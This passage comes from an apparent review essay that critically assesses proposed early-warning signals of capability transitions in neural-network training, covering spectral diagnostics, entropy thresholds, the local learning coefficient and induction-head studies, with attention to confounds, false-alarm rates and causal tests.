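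Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026) take a third approach in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, starting from the model's outputs. At each step, they record the log-probability the model gives to the correct answer on 100 fixed training examples, and summarise the spread of those values with 19 quantiles. Over a short window of training, they fit a linear rule that predicts each set of quantiles from the ones before. A high prediction error, or residual, means that the outputs have stopped changing in a simple, regular way.

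### Where the early warnings come from

Xu's paper on the spectral edge covers a model with 51 million weights, trained on children's stories from four different random starts, and GPT-2, which has 124 million. Its summary also mentions warnings 600 to 1,700 steps before grokking, but neither of these models grokked. The warnings come from much smaller transformers, with about 290,000 weights, that Xu trained on arithmetic modulo 97 in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026).

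Most of that range comes from measuring curvature. Xu compared the weights after training on batch A then batch B with the weights after training on B then A. If the gradients were the same everywhere in weight space, the order would make no difference, so a large discrepancy indicates curvature. Four of the six operations grokked, with three seeds each, and in all 12 of those runs the discrepancy passed its threshold 600 to 1,600 steps before test accuracy reached 90%. The 1,700-step figure matches one illustrated run, in which a spectral gap began to shrink at step 1,400 and the model grokked at step 3,100. That gap was between singular values of an attention matrix, not of stacked updates.

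*Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (Xu, 2026) has the strongest test of the edge itself. It tracked the gap between the second and third values for the stacked updates of 36 runs. The gap shrank by a factor of 15 to 110 in all 12 runs that grokked, and by a comparable amount in one of the 24 controls. Eighteen of the controls either had no weight decay or differed from the grokking runs in both task and weight decay. The other six are more informative because they differed only in the formula, and the control whose gap shrank was one of them. Xu's two papers on the small models describe this exception differently. One describes it as a run without weight decay that grokked late, which would not be a false alarm, and the other as a formula that did not grok.

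The gap separates the two groups well, but the evidence is retrospective. The shrinkage factor compares the gap early in training with the gap after grokking, and a lab monitoring a run would not yet have the later value.

Truong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 97 with ten seeds, and the models grokked after 14,360 steps on average. In every run, entropy dropped by more than 0.05 within five measurements at some point before grokking, and the first such drop came 1,020 steps ahead on average. Truong and colleagues also report that in every run entropy fell below a critical threshold of 0.609 before the model generalised. But 0.609 is the average entropy at grokking, and individual runs grokked at values between 0.584 and 0.654. If entropy falls steadily, as they describe, the run that grokked at 0.654 had not yet reached the threshold, so the claim cannot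 be right. In a separate set of five runs, three grokked above the threshold.

The same paper gives a formula that predicts the steps remaining before grokking from the distance to the threshold. The formula explains about half of the variation, with a margin of roughly 6,000 steps either way. The more impressive error of about 4% is for forecasts made one step before grokking, when almost nothing is left to forecast. On a different task, combining permutations of five objects, the sharp drop in entropy came before grokking in only five of ten runs. Truong and colleagues attribute this to a detection window that was too long for runs that grokked so quickly.

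Wang and colleagues have the best protocol of the three, because they fixed their alarm rule in advance, tried it on new seeds and reported the false alarms. The rule raises an alarm when the residual exceeds ten times the run's own baseline in two consecutive windows. They also published what would have happened under looser and stricter rules:

| Alarm rule | Grokking runs detected (of 5) | False alarms (of 12 other runs) | Median lead in steps |
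|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times baseline, once | 5 | 11 | 1,774 |
| 10 times baseline, twice running | 4 | 6 | 1,068 |
| 20 times baseline, once | 2 | 3 | – |

The residual ranked the runs well: the grokking run scored higher in about 56 of the 60 possible pairings of a grokking run with a non-grokking run (an AUROC of 0.93). But the chosen rule also raised an alarm in half the runs that never grokked. With only four true detections, the median lead is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 142 to 2,426 steps. On a different set of seeds, the same rule detected no grokking runs at all. A measurement can therefore rank finished runs well and still make a poor alarm, because an alarm needs a threshold that works on the next run.

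### Ruling out simpler explanations

Weight decay is the most serious confound. Verma (2026), in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, varied it in models of 0.82 to 85 million weights. In the main series of 210 runs, the boundary between memorising and grokking lay at a weight decay of about 0.016, and nearly every run grokked once weight decay reached 0.1. Raising it from 0.1 to 2.0 cut the average time to grok from 1,090 epochs to 83. At 10, the attention heads collapsed into identical patterns.

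Someone who read only the configuration file could therefore predict fairly well whether a run would grok, and roughly when. If the control runs have a different weight decay from the grokking runs, a spectral measure may reflect only that difference. This problem affects many of Xu's controls, and probably Wang and colleagues' ranking too, since their runs covered five weight-decay settings. A better comparison keeps weight decay fixed and varies the task, as Xu did in six runs, or varies only the seed.

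The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, is a confound in Xu's GPT-2 experiment. At step 17,800, training switched from one collection of web text to another, and the learning rate went from a gradually falling schedule to a constant. The spectral edge responded within 200 to 400 steps. Xu presents this as detecting the change of data, but either change could explain it, and a window that spans the switch mixes updates made under both learning-rate schedules. A run that changed only the learning rate would help separate the two explanations. In any case, the validation loss, measured on text held back from training, had already dropped from 3.291 to 3.162 at the first checkpoint on the new data.

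Learning rate also affects how much warning a signal appears to give. Xu repeated the small-model experiments at six learning rates, for 108 runs in all. At the slowest rate, the curvature signal appeared in the first 5% of the time to grokking, a lead of 95%. At one of the faster rates the lead was only 24%, and at the fastest the signal coincided with grokking. A signal that appears almost at the start gives little idea of when grokking will come. It also doesn't show whether grokking will come, because the curvature grew 30- to 50-fold even in runs that never grokked. It grew far more in the runs that did, but early in training the two groups overlapped.

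The analyst's choices can also create a lead. In the 51-million-weight model, with a window of ten updates, the validation loss changed one checkpoint before the spectral edge. With a window of 20, the edge changed first. With a window of 25, it led by four checkpoints, though the correlation had a magnitude of only 0.15. Xu attributes this to longer windows averaging over more of the training history. That may be so, but whether the edge leads the loss still depends partly on the window chosen.

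Choosing which gap to follow raises a similar problem. In the 51-million-weight model, Xu followed the ratio between the second and third singular values. In GPT-2 that ratio had the weakest correlation with the loss, and Xu used the ratio between the third and fourth, which had the strongest. Yet Xu reports that the largest-ratio rule placed the edge in GPT-2 after the first or second value, rather than the third. Picking the best-fitting ratio afterwards inflates the correlation of 0.87. A fair test would fix the rule on one model and apply it unchanged to the next.

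Comparing a measurement with a random baseline shows whether a number that looks meaningful would have turned up anyway. In the small models, Xu found that almost all the curvature lay outside the few directions in which the weights were moving, a fraction of 1.000 to three decimal places. But the model has about 290,000 weights and Xu used at most 24 directions, so 24 random directions would also give 1.000. Xu recognised this and instead compared the small fractions that lay inside the directions. The directions of actual movement captured 1.8 to 2.9 times as much of the curvature signal as random ones did.

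Some random baselines are too easy to beat. Xu argues that the edge in the 51-million-weight model is real because random noise would give ratios close to 1, well below the observed 1.75. That calculation assumes noise of equal strength in every direction, but Xu also finds that the noise varies between directions hundreds of times more than this assumption allows. Beating this baseline therefore shows only that the updates have some structure. More demanding baselines use real training. Verma, for example, trained models on random labels, which follow no rule. Verma's measure of how much attention heads differ in focus reached the same order of magnitude in those models as in some that learned real arithmetic, although the two remained statistically distinguishable.

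A spectral measure should also outperform measurements that take less compute. An obvious comparison is the weight norm, the overall size of the weights, since Barez and colleagues note that experimenters can cause or prevent grokking by controlling it at the start of training. Wang and colleagues found that the norm was still a strong indicator of which runs would grok, but that the residual added information within a run. When they disturbed the weights slightly, windows with a high residual were about three times as sensitive as windows with a low one, whereas windows with a high norm were less sensitive than windows with a low norm.

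Truong and colleagues likewise found that distance from the entropy threshold explained 51% of the variation in time remaining until grokking, against 7% for the weight norm. They also kept entropy from falling by mixing each example's activations with a little of another's. This delayed grokking by about 5,000 steps, and by about 8,300 when they held the weight norm to its usual course. The result makes it unlikely that entropy is just a substitute for the norm, although, as they acknowledge, mixing activations could slow training in other ways. They did not test the simplest predictor, the number of steps already taken. Entropy and the time remaining both fall steadily over a run, so the step count might also predict the time remaining well.

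Drift speed, the length of the average update, is an easily computed alternative to the spectral edge. In the 51-million-weight model, the edge tracked validation loss more closely than drift speed did in two seeds and less closely in the other two. For GPT-2, Xu concedes that the edge offers no practical advantage over measuring validation loss directly. Xu's case for the edge therefore depends on situations like grokking, in which the loss does not show in advance that a change is coming.

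### Reading a measurement too early

Even a valid measurement can mislead if someone takes it at the wrong moment. Researchers often want to describe the solution a network has found, and it is tempting to measure it as soon as test accuracy rises. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, examines what goes wrong. (Truong was also first author of the spectral entropy paper.)

The audit mainly concerns effective rank, which is related to spectral entropy and estimates how many directions a matrix really uses. One common formula gives 2.8 for a matrix with singular values 10, 8, 1.2 and 1.0. Truong measured the effective rank of the embedding, the part of a network that turns each input number into a list of values. The networks were multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are simpler networks without attention, and Truong held the overall size of each network's weights at a set value.

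Effective rank measured at the moment of grokking can be a poor guide to the complexity of a network's final solution. Two networks with slightly different weight sizes had effective ranks of about 46 and 48 at that point. After much more training, the first, which had never fully generalised, was still at about 42, while the second had fallen to about 12. Across the MLPs that did generalise, the rank at grokking was three to five times its final value, compared with 1.3 to 1.5 times in a transformer.

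The embedding usually finished compressing long after the network had generalised, at least 10,000 steps later in the MLPs. Architecture affected the delay. When Truong added LayerNorm, a standard component that rescales activations, to a transformer and changed nothing else, the share of the compression complete at grokking fell from 87% to 25%. Two models could therefore differ in rank at grokking solely because one contains LayerNorm.

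Truong turned these findings into a procedure for checking a metric. It separately records when a network groks and when the metric settles, and it excludes networks that never fully generalised. It also flags runs that ended too soon to tell, and checks that the final value has levelled off, because some MLPs reached a plateau after grokking and then compressed a second time. If too few networks remain for a comparison, the procedure gives no verdict.

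Truong also reports that one of his own findings did not carry over from MLPs to transformers. In the small MLPs, the larger the permitted weight size, the lower the final rank, with a rank correlation of −1.0. A preregistered test in transformers found a correlation of +0.14.

The audit weakens early warnings less than it weakens descriptions of what a network has learned, because a warning can be useful even if the quantity behind it is still changing. But the entropy threshold of 0.609 should not be read as a property of the finished solution, since entropy kept falling after grokking in all ten runs used to set it. Claims that "compression" comes before or after generalisation also need to name the matrix measured, because the timing depends on it. The entropy of activations in Truong and colleagues' transformers dropped before grokking, while the rank of the embedding in Truong's MLPs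 fell mostly afterwards.

### Finding what has changed

A spectral signal can show that something is changing without showing what is changing. For example, Truong and colleagues trained an MLP on modular addition as a control. Its spectral entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, far below the level at which transformers grok, but its test accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 steps.

The two networks differed in how closely the main directions of their activations matched the sine and cosine waves that the rotation circuit uses. In transformers, this match improved as entropy fell, with an average correlation of −0.82 across five seeds. In the MLP, the match stayed at about 0.05. Both networks had concentrated their activations into fewer directions, but only the transformer had concentrated them on something that solved the task. Entropy could not distinguish the two cases. Measuring the match could,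 but it required knowing the circuit, and spectral measures are supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

Xu could not locate the spectral edge with standard interpretability tools. If the edge corresponded to a single attention head, most of its leading direction would lie in that head's weights. The largest share in any head was about 14%, barely above the 12.5% expected from an even spread over eight heads. Moving the weights along that direction changed the activations in about 40 of 128 dimensions, so the direction did not match a simple feature either. Xu then trained a sparse autoencoder and checked whether the edge's leading directions affected the same autoencoder features. Their effects overlapped no more than those of random directions.

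Xu had more success by asking which inputs the edge affects. Xu moved the weights slightly along an edge direction, recorded how much the activations changed for every pair of numbers, and grouped the pairs by their sum. For addition, the changes formed a wave pattern with up to 40% of its strength at a single frequency, compared with 2% if the strength were spread evenly. Multiplication showed no such pattern until Xu relabelled the numbers by their discrete logarithms, which turn multiplication modulo 97 into addition. The main direction's concentration at a single frequency then rose almost sixfold.

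The method worked less well on the other two tasks. For subtraction, the edge directions were no more concentrated than the directions Xu treats as noise. For a² + b², Xu tried five ways of organising the inputs, and none showed a dominant frequency. Combining the patterns for addition and multiplication explained only 16% of the variation. Even in arithmetic, where Xu knew the exact rule each network was learning, the edge had a clear interpretation in only two of the four tasks.

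Xu expects language to be harder, because nobody knows in advance which patterns to look for, and calls discovering them "the hard problem".

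## Checking whether a signal predicts before the event

An internal measurement gives early warning only if someone can read it before the event. Researchers found most of the published warnings retrospectively. They knew from a finished run when a model had grokked or learned a skill, and they searched the saved checkpoints for something that had changed earlier. In a prospective test, researchers fix the measurement, the threshold and the prediction before they observe the outcome.

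Searching backwards from a jump in ability easily turns up meaningless warnings. Suppose a researcher tries 20 independent measurements, and each has a 10% chance of moving noticeably in the 1,000 steps before the jump by coincidence. The chance that at least one of them moves is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. If the researcher picks a single measurement in advance, the chance is only 10%. Biderman and colleagues use Charles Darwin as their example of predicting in advance. In 1862 he examined an orchid from Madagascar whose nectar lay nearly 30 cm deep, and predicted that a moth with a long enough tongue to reach it must live there. Naturalists found the moth more than four decades later.

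Researchers can also choose a rule using some finished runs and then apply it to others they have not examined. Wang, Ying and Kanamori tested their grokking alarm this way, and it went off in half the runs that never grokked.

The local learning coefficient (LLC) is the best-developed candidate for a general warning signal. Unlike a progress measure, it can be used without knowing in advance which circuit to look for.

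### The local learning coefficient

The LLC comes from singular learning theory. It is the λ in the formula that weighed a shortcut against the intended solution, n × L + λ × ln(n). Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it by counting the weight settings near a trained network that do almost as well as the network itself. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is less than ε above the minimum. As ε shrinks, so does the volume, and for small ε it is proportional to

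ε^λ

(in some cases with an extra logarithmic factor). The exponent λ is the LLC.

For example, if a network has a single weight w and its loss is w², the loss stays below ε as long as w lies between −ε^(1/2) and ε^(1/2). That interval has length 2ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4) and λ is 1/4.

| Permitted loss ε | Length of interval for w² | Length of interval for w⁴ |
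|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.63 |
| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 0.000001 | 0.002 | 0.063 |

Each row divides the permitted loss by 100, which shrinks the interval for w² tenfold but the interval for w⁴ only about threefold. The w⁴ network is therefore easier to specify. Lau and colleagues describe λ as the number of extra bits needed to halve an error that is already small.

The steepness of the valley does not affect λ. If the loss is 100w², every interval is a tenth as long as for w², but it still shrinks tenfold from row to row. A weight that does not affect the loss contributes nothing. When the loss is a sum of separate terms, their contributions add up, so a network with loss w₁² + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴ has an LLC of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1. Simpler measures based on curvature cannot distinguish w⁴ from a weight that the network never uses, because both have zero curvature at the minimum.

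In the formula, the loss falls and λ rises when the Bayesian learner switches from the simpler solution to the more accurate one. If gradient descent behaves similarly, a rise in the LLC should mark the formation of new structure.

### Estimating it

Nobody can measure a volume directly in a space with millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues instead let the weights wander a little way from the checkpoint and record how much the loss rises:

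estimated λ = nβ × (average loss while wandering − loss at the checkpoint)

The wandering resembles training. At each step the program moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss on a small batch of data, adds random noise, and pulls the weights back towards the checkpoint. The number nβ sets the strength of the loss relative to the noise. If many nearby settings of the weights work about equally well, the noise raises the loss only slightly and the estimate is low. The formula gives the right answers for the one-weight networks. With a negligible pull and enough steps, w² averages 1/(2nβ) and w⁴ averages 1/(4nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives 1/2 and 1/4.

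In practice, the pull is large enough to matter. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sets nβ to 21.7 and the strength of the pull to 100 for its main language model. With those values, the formula gives about 0.15 for a loss of w² and 0.49 for a loss of 100w², although the true coefficient is 0.5 for both. An estimate can therefore rise because a valley has become steeper, even though steepness doesn't affect the theoretical LLC.

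Researchers can check estimates of the local learning coefficient (LLC) against the true value in only a few kinds of network. Lau and colleagues did so in deep linear networks, which only multiply and add, and found the estimates accurate in networks with up to 100 million weights. For other networks, they recommend comparing values between similar models and not reading much into any single number. The theory also defines the LLC at a minimum of the loss, and a network in the middle of training is usually not at one. Hoogland and colleagues still got stable estimates throughout training, provided the pull keeping the sampler near the network's current weights was strong enough.

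The sampler needs tuning as well. Hoogland and colleagues warn that settings that work at the end of training can make the estimates diverge earlier in the run, when a warning would matter most. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) reports that the sampler needed tuning to stay numerically stable, and uses between 400 and 2,000 steps depending on the experiment. A lab monitoring a new run would have to choose these settings before it knew how the run would end.

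Training settings affect the LLC too. When Lau and colleagues trained an image classifier with a higher learning rate, smaller batches or more momentum, its LLC was lower. A lab that changes its learning rate partway through a run may therefore see the LLC change without any new structure forming. The same confound affected Xu's spectral measurements of GPT-2.

The estimates also take a lot of compute. For each checkpoint of a model with only 3 million weights, Hoogland and colleagues ran 20 separate walks of 200 steps, or 4,000 steps per estimate. A dozen or so estimates therefore take about as many steps as the whole 50,000-step training run. The full curve took around 200 hours on one GPU, though for repeat runs they used fewer walks and needed only about two hours on a different type of chip. They expect the number of steps per estimate to stay roughly constant as models grow, so for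 long runs the method would take less compute relative to training.

### Stages in two small transformers

Hoogland and colleagues used the LLC to divide two training runs into stages. The first model was the 3-million-weight language model, a two-layer, attention-only transformer. They computed its LLC throughout training and set the boundaries between stages at plateaus, where the curve briefly stopped rising or falling. After setting these boundaries, they searched for changes in the model's structure and behaviour within each stage.

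| Training steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | The model learns which token tends to follow which. |
| 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | It learns common sequences of three or four tokens and starts to use word position. |
| 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.6 | Heads that attend to the previous token develop. |
| 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.6 | Induction heads form, and the model gains more from context. |
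| 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.8 | No significant change found. |

Each match rests on a separate test. For the first stage, they compared the model's predictions with the frequencies of token pairs in the data, and the two were closest at around step 900. For the second, they measured the loss on the 1,000 most common short sequences. They also set the model's information about word position to zero, which began to hurt performance only after step 900. For induction heads, they used scores like those of Olsson and colleagues.

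These tests make the stages believable, and similar divisions appeared when the researchers retrained the model from other random starts. But the stages cover the whole run, and the researchers had many measurements to choose from, so they were likely to find some change in most stages even if the boundaries were slightly wrong. The matches are also loose in places. For example, the previous-token heads kept developing through the fourth stage. Hoogland and colleagues call the evidence "suggestive" and leave open whether changes in the LLC and in structure are causally connected.

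The second model had about 50,000 weights and learned to work out a hidden linear rule from examples in its input. Between steps 40,000 and 320,000, its loss improved by only 0.12, but its LLC fell by about 56. Meanwhile, it got worse at handling unusually large inputs, and many weights in its final normalisation layer, which rescales activations, went to zero. This is the result closest to a safety problem, because the model improved on ordinary data while becoming less reliable on unusual data. The LLC reflected a change that the loss hardly showed, but the theory had not predicted the fall, and Hoogland and colleagues say that no current account of how networks develop explains it. A direct test on large inputs also revealed the problem, but someone would have to think of running it.

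Neither experiment shows that the LLC can give advance warning. The researchers smoothed the whole curve before looking for plateaus, and no one can tell that a pause is brief until the curve moves again. Someone watching the run live would have learned of a boundary some time after the model passed it.

The language model did contain one earlier sign. During the second stage, the heads that would later make up the induction circuit began to read from and write to the same part of the model's shared activations. No measurement of the model's outputs or attention had changed yet, and induction heads formed at least 2,000 steps later. But Hoogland and colleagues knew which heads to examine only because they had seen the finished circuit. In a live training run, they would have had to watch every pair of heads and guess which connections would become part of a circuit.

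### Following single attention heads

The LLC of a whole network shows that something has changed, but not where. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, narrowed the measurement in two ways, using the same kind of two-layer language model. To get the coefficient of one head, they varied only that head's weights and held the others fixed. To find out what kind of text a head matters for, they computed the loss on a single kind of text, such as computer code.

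The curves for all the heads looked alike at first, then separated. A standard clustering algorithm, given only the curves, sorted the heads into groups that matched the types the researchers had assigned from the heads' behaviour. In the second layer, heads that follow a simple rule, such as induction or matching brackets, ended with lower coefficients than heads that had memorised many common token sequences. The researchers also used the measurements to find a circuit nobody had described before, in which heads in both layers work together to predict longer sequences.

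The test on code is stronger evidence than the clustering, because the measurement came before the check and the prediction could have failed. Two induction heads had nearly the same coefficient on general text, but one had a clearly higher coefficient on code. Wang and colleagues predicted that this head specialised in patterns common in code. They then disabled each head and looked at where the model's predictions worsened most. For the head with the higher code coefficient, those passages were full of punctuation and special characters, which fits the prediction.

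However, the prediction was about a finished model, not about what would happen later in training. The clustering also used curves from the complete run. Wang and colleagues say their method depends on how the coefficients develop over time, so someone halfway through a run would have only half the information. In a November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues add that researchers have so far demonstrated these per-head measurements only on toy models.

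### The dispute over the theory

Joar Skalse (2023) argues in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* that the theory fails to explain why neural networks generalise, although some of its supporters had seemed to claim that it did. A network can usually fit its training data in many ways that would fail on new data, so explaining generalisation requires explaining why training finds a good one. According to singular learning theory, a Bayesian learner with enough data will favour solutions with a low LLC. Skalse objects that a function with a low LLC need not be simple. He describes a learner that fits polynomials with 15 redundant parameters, arranged so that a complicated polynomial has a lower LLC than a simple one. This learner satisfies the theory's assumptions but would still generalise badly.

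Skalse also objects that the main theorems concern the limit of unlimited data. Classical statistics already explains why a learner generalises in that limit, but the puzzle is why networks generalise so well with much less data. He does not object that the theory describes Bayesian learning instead of gradient descent, because he thinks the two behave similarly in practice.

In the discussion under the post, Daniel Murfet conceded the main point. He said the theory shows how a model with far more parameters than it needs can generalise, but gives no deep reason why neural networks in particular do so. He saw its value in "understanding phase transitions and emergent structure". Skalse had already written that the theory might help there, so the two hardly disagree about the use that matters for early warning. Other replies defended the theory more firmly, and several people called the polynomial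 example pathological. Patrick Forré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, pointed out that the coefficient does account for how parameters map to functions, and that the theory shows a Bayesian learner's expected error on new data is about λ/n above the minimum after n examples.

Dmitry Vaintrob argues in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* that the error in the theory's approximations could be enormous for any realistic amount of data, because networks have so many dimensions. Murfet had told Skalse that this was an empirical question, and that the formulas had worked surprisingly well in small models with fairly little data.

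For early warning, the dispute matters less than whether the estimated LLC reliably moves before models acquire dangerous abilities. If it does, it would be useful even if the theory behind it were wrong, just as barometers were useful before anyone could model the weather. Without that reliability, proving the theory correct would not make the LLC useful for early warning. Skalse's example does weaken the earlier argument that training favours simple shortcuts over complicated intended solutions. "Simple" there means a low LLC, and a solution with a low LLC may not be the one a person would call a shortcut.

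### What has been shown in advance

Barez and colleagues conclude that nearly all demonstrations of internal changes leading to changes in behaviour are retrospective. This includes the evidence for the LLC, which nobody has yet used to predict a transition before it happened. But they do think useful lead times exist. In one study, circuits for recalling facts formed while a model's factual knowledge was on a plateau, before its performance improved rapidly. In another, attention heads began to follow the grammatical structure of sentences before the model's grammar improved. In both cases, the researchers already knew which ability would develop.

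Newer work has not changed this. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026), also from November, applies ideas from physics to Pythia-1.4B, a much larger model than those in the LLC experiments. It measures how activations move from layer to layer, rather than the LLC, and reports that two quantities jumped together between training steps 256 and 512. That is roughly 0.5 to 1.1 billion tokens into training, earlier than induction heads formed in the models that Olsson and colleagues studied, so the jump could be a precursor. But the jump was found after training, in 19 saved checkpoints of a model released in 2023. By coincidence, one of the two quantities also had its post-jump value at step 0, so an alarm based on it alone would have gone off before training began.

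In 2023, Mikhail Samin asked whether anyone could see what a network was about to learn before it learned it. That question remains open. Any proposed signal also has to be compared with a simple baseline, the timing observed in an earlier run. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers train the same model from different random starts, abilities generally emerge at similar points, with some exceptions. A lab that has trained a model once can therefore predict the timing in a repeat run from its records of the first.

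### Forecasts that do look ahead

Some researchers have actually forecast what a language model will do. In 2023, for example, Stella Biderman and others tried to predict which passages a large model would memorise, using smaller models and the large model's own early checkpoints. They also worked out how a developer should divide a fixed forecasting budget between a larger trial model and more training text.

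They argued that such a forecast should above all avoid misses. If it wrongly predicts that a model will memorise a private document, the developer wastes a cheap trial run, but if it misses a document that the model will memorise, the developer pays for a full training run and gets a model that leaks it. Even a method that catches 80 out of 100 such documents misses the other 20.

The 2026 paper by Biderman and colleagues cites a 2025 study by Prashanth and others as a further step in this work. The forecasts still fall short of what a developer would need for individual passages. Acting on a forecast can also make it wrong, so a developer who removes the documents it lists would need a new forecast for those that remain. Barez and colleagues describe experiments in which deleting some personal information from the training data increased the memorisation of what was left, and adding one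 person's information made the model memorise other people's about 7.5 times as much.

Snell and colleagues (2024) used small models to forecast whether larger ones would have an ability. When several small models all score at chance on a task, fine-tuning them on examples of the task may make the stronger ones start to succeed, and with more examples some weaker ones will too. Fine-tuning moves the point at which the ability appears towards less capable models. Snell and colleagues measured how far it moves for different amounts of fine-tuning data and fitted a curve, which they call an emergence law. The law predicts whether an ability will have appeared in models trained with up to four times as much compute as the small ones. That is roughly enough to train a model with twice as many weights on twice as much text, so the forecast covers a moderately larger model but not one a hundred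 times larger.

Biderman and colleagues also report that researchers have recently extended the methods for predicting a model's final loss to predict its scores on some benchmarks. Barez and colleagues still consider forecasting underdeveloped for the wider range of abilities that matter for safety.

None of these forecasts depends on looking inside a model. To test for memorisation, a researcher gives the model the start of a passage and checks whether it completes the rest. For an emergence law, a developer needs the weights to fine-tune the model, but only has to measure its scores. A method that Jones and colleagues published in 2025 for forecasting rare harmful behaviour in use doesn't require looking inside the model either. It estimates how likely each query in a small sample is to draw out a harmful answer, then extrapolates from the highest probabilities to as many as a thousand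 times more queries. Some forecasts of misaligned traits do use activations, but they concern fine-tuning.

The best argument for internal signals is that behavioural forecasts require someone to name the behaviour first. Nobody can fit an emergence law for an ability they have not thought of, or collect fine-tuning examples of it. The LLC can be measured without naming a behaviour, but Hoogland and colleagues expect only large changes, such as a model learning to use context, to stand out in its curve. A smaller change could be dangerous and still go unnoticed. The LLC also does not show whether a change it registers is dangerous. All four boundaries in the language model that Hoogland and colleagues studied came from ordinary progress in predicting text, and a safety team would have had to investigate each one to find that out.

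### How many alarms would be real

Even an accurate detector will produce mostly false alarms if the event is rare. Suppose a lab saves 500 checkpoints during a run, and a dangerous transition is about to happen at one of them. The detector has a 95% chance of raising an alarm at that checkpoint (its sensitivity) and a 2% chance at any other (its false-positive rate). The lab should expect 0.95 real alarms and 499 × 0.02, or about 10, false ones, so about one alarm in eleven is real.

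| What changes | Real alarms expected | False alarms expected | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.95 | 10 | 9% |
| Sensitivity rises to 100% | 1 | 10 | 9% |
| False-positive rate falls to 0.2% | 0.95 | 1 | 49% |
| False-positive rate rises to 10% | 0.95 | 50 | 2% |
| Only one run in 20 has a dangerous transition (totals for 20 runs) | 0.95 | 200 | 0.5% |

Perfect sensitivity barely raises the share of alarms that are real, but cutting false positives to a tenth raises it to about half. The last row may be the most realistic, because most training runs presumably contain no dangerous transition. Waiting for two alarms in a row may not remove many false ones, because the weights change little between neighbouring checkpoints, so their errors usually aren't independent. Waiting also uses up lead time.

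Whether ten false alarms are too many depends on how the lab responds to an alarm. If the lab stops a training run that costs millions of dollars, people will soon learn to ignore the alarm. If it runs thorough behavioural tests, the alarm could be very useful, because the lab would test about 11 checkpoints instead of 500 and still have a 95% chance of including the one that matters.

To be 95% confident that an alarm catches at least 95% of events, researchers would have to test it on 59 independent events without a miss. They don't know of anywhere near 59 dangerous transitions, so they would have to use harmless ones, such as the formation of induction heads, and assume that dangerous ones produce the same signal.

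## Checking that a structure causes a behaviour and recurs in other models

A structure can form reliably before an ability appears without helping to produce it. That may not matter to someone who only wants a warning, but a lab that wants to prevent the ability has to know whether blocking the structure would also block the ability, and whether the structure will form in the next model it trains. Researchers have studied these questions most closely for induction heads and a group of attention heads that track grammatical relations.

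### What removing a component shows

The usual causal test is ablation, in which researchers switch off a component of a finished model, for example by setting its output to zero, and see what the model can no longer do. Olsson and colleagues used it to study in-context learning, the improvement a model gets from material in its prompt without any change to its weights. In small models made only of attention layers, almost all of this improvement came from the induction heads. Olsson and colleagues did not ablate their full-scale models.

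Later ablations gave less consistent results. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) switched off every induction head in three models that were predicting artificial sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights fell to chance, while the one with 3 billion did much worse than before but stayed above chance. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) removed only the strongest induction head from small public models. This clearly damaged copying in three of them but had a weak effect in the GPT-2 family. Removing the MLP block in the same layer, which processes each position separately, did about as much damage or more.

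Removing one head at a time can also hide what the heads do. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer transformer on a matching task. Each sequence contained two handwritten characters, each with a label, then one of the characters again, and the model had to give its label. The labels changed from one sequence to the next, so the model had to find the answer earlier in the sequence. It reached 99.99% accuracy, and all eight heads in its second layer behaved at least somewhat like induction heads. Removing the strongest head lowered accuracy by only one or two percentage points, and removing any other head made almost no difference. But the model still reached 98% accuracy when the researchers switched off every second-layer head except the strongest, so the small drops from removing single heads don't show that none of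 the heads mattered.

Even a perfect ablation tests only the finished model. A network may need a structure in order to learn something and later stop using it. Conversely, Saphra warned that removing a leftover structure may do damage only because the rest of the network has come to depend on it. To find out whether forming a structure produced an ability, researchers have to change how it forms and retrain the model.

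### Making induction heads easier to form

Olsson and colleagues did this by altering the architecture. An attention head decides where to look by comparing the current position with a list of numbers, called a key, at each earlier position. Normally the key describes the token at that position. An induction head needs it to describe the token before, which is why the circuit needs an earlier head in another layer. The researchers "smeared" the keys by mixing each one with its neighbour's:

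new key = s × own key + (1 − s) × previous position's key

Each head learns its own value of s, between 0 and 1. In the sequence A B C A B, a head with s near 0 has B's key at the position that holds C. It can therefore attend from the final B directly to that position and copy C, without using another layer.

If induction heads drive in-context learning, one-layer models with smeared keys should acquire it, though ordinary one-layer models barely do. Two-layer models with smeared keys should acquire it earlier than usual. If induction heads were only one of several causes, part of the improvement in the two-layer models should come early and the rest at the usual time. The one-layer models did gain in-context learning, and in the two-layer models the whole transition moved earlier.

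Olsson and colleagues raise the possibility that the important event is a model learning to pass information from one layer to the next, which would make induction heads and many other mechanisms possible at the same time. The one-layer result also counts against this rival explanation, because a one-layer model cannot pass information between layers, yet it still improved. But the researchers trained smeared-key models only with one and two layers, and ran each model once. They concluded that induction heads are the minimum a transformer needs for a large gain from context, and that bigger models may have other mechanisms.

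### Suppressing the heads that follow grammar

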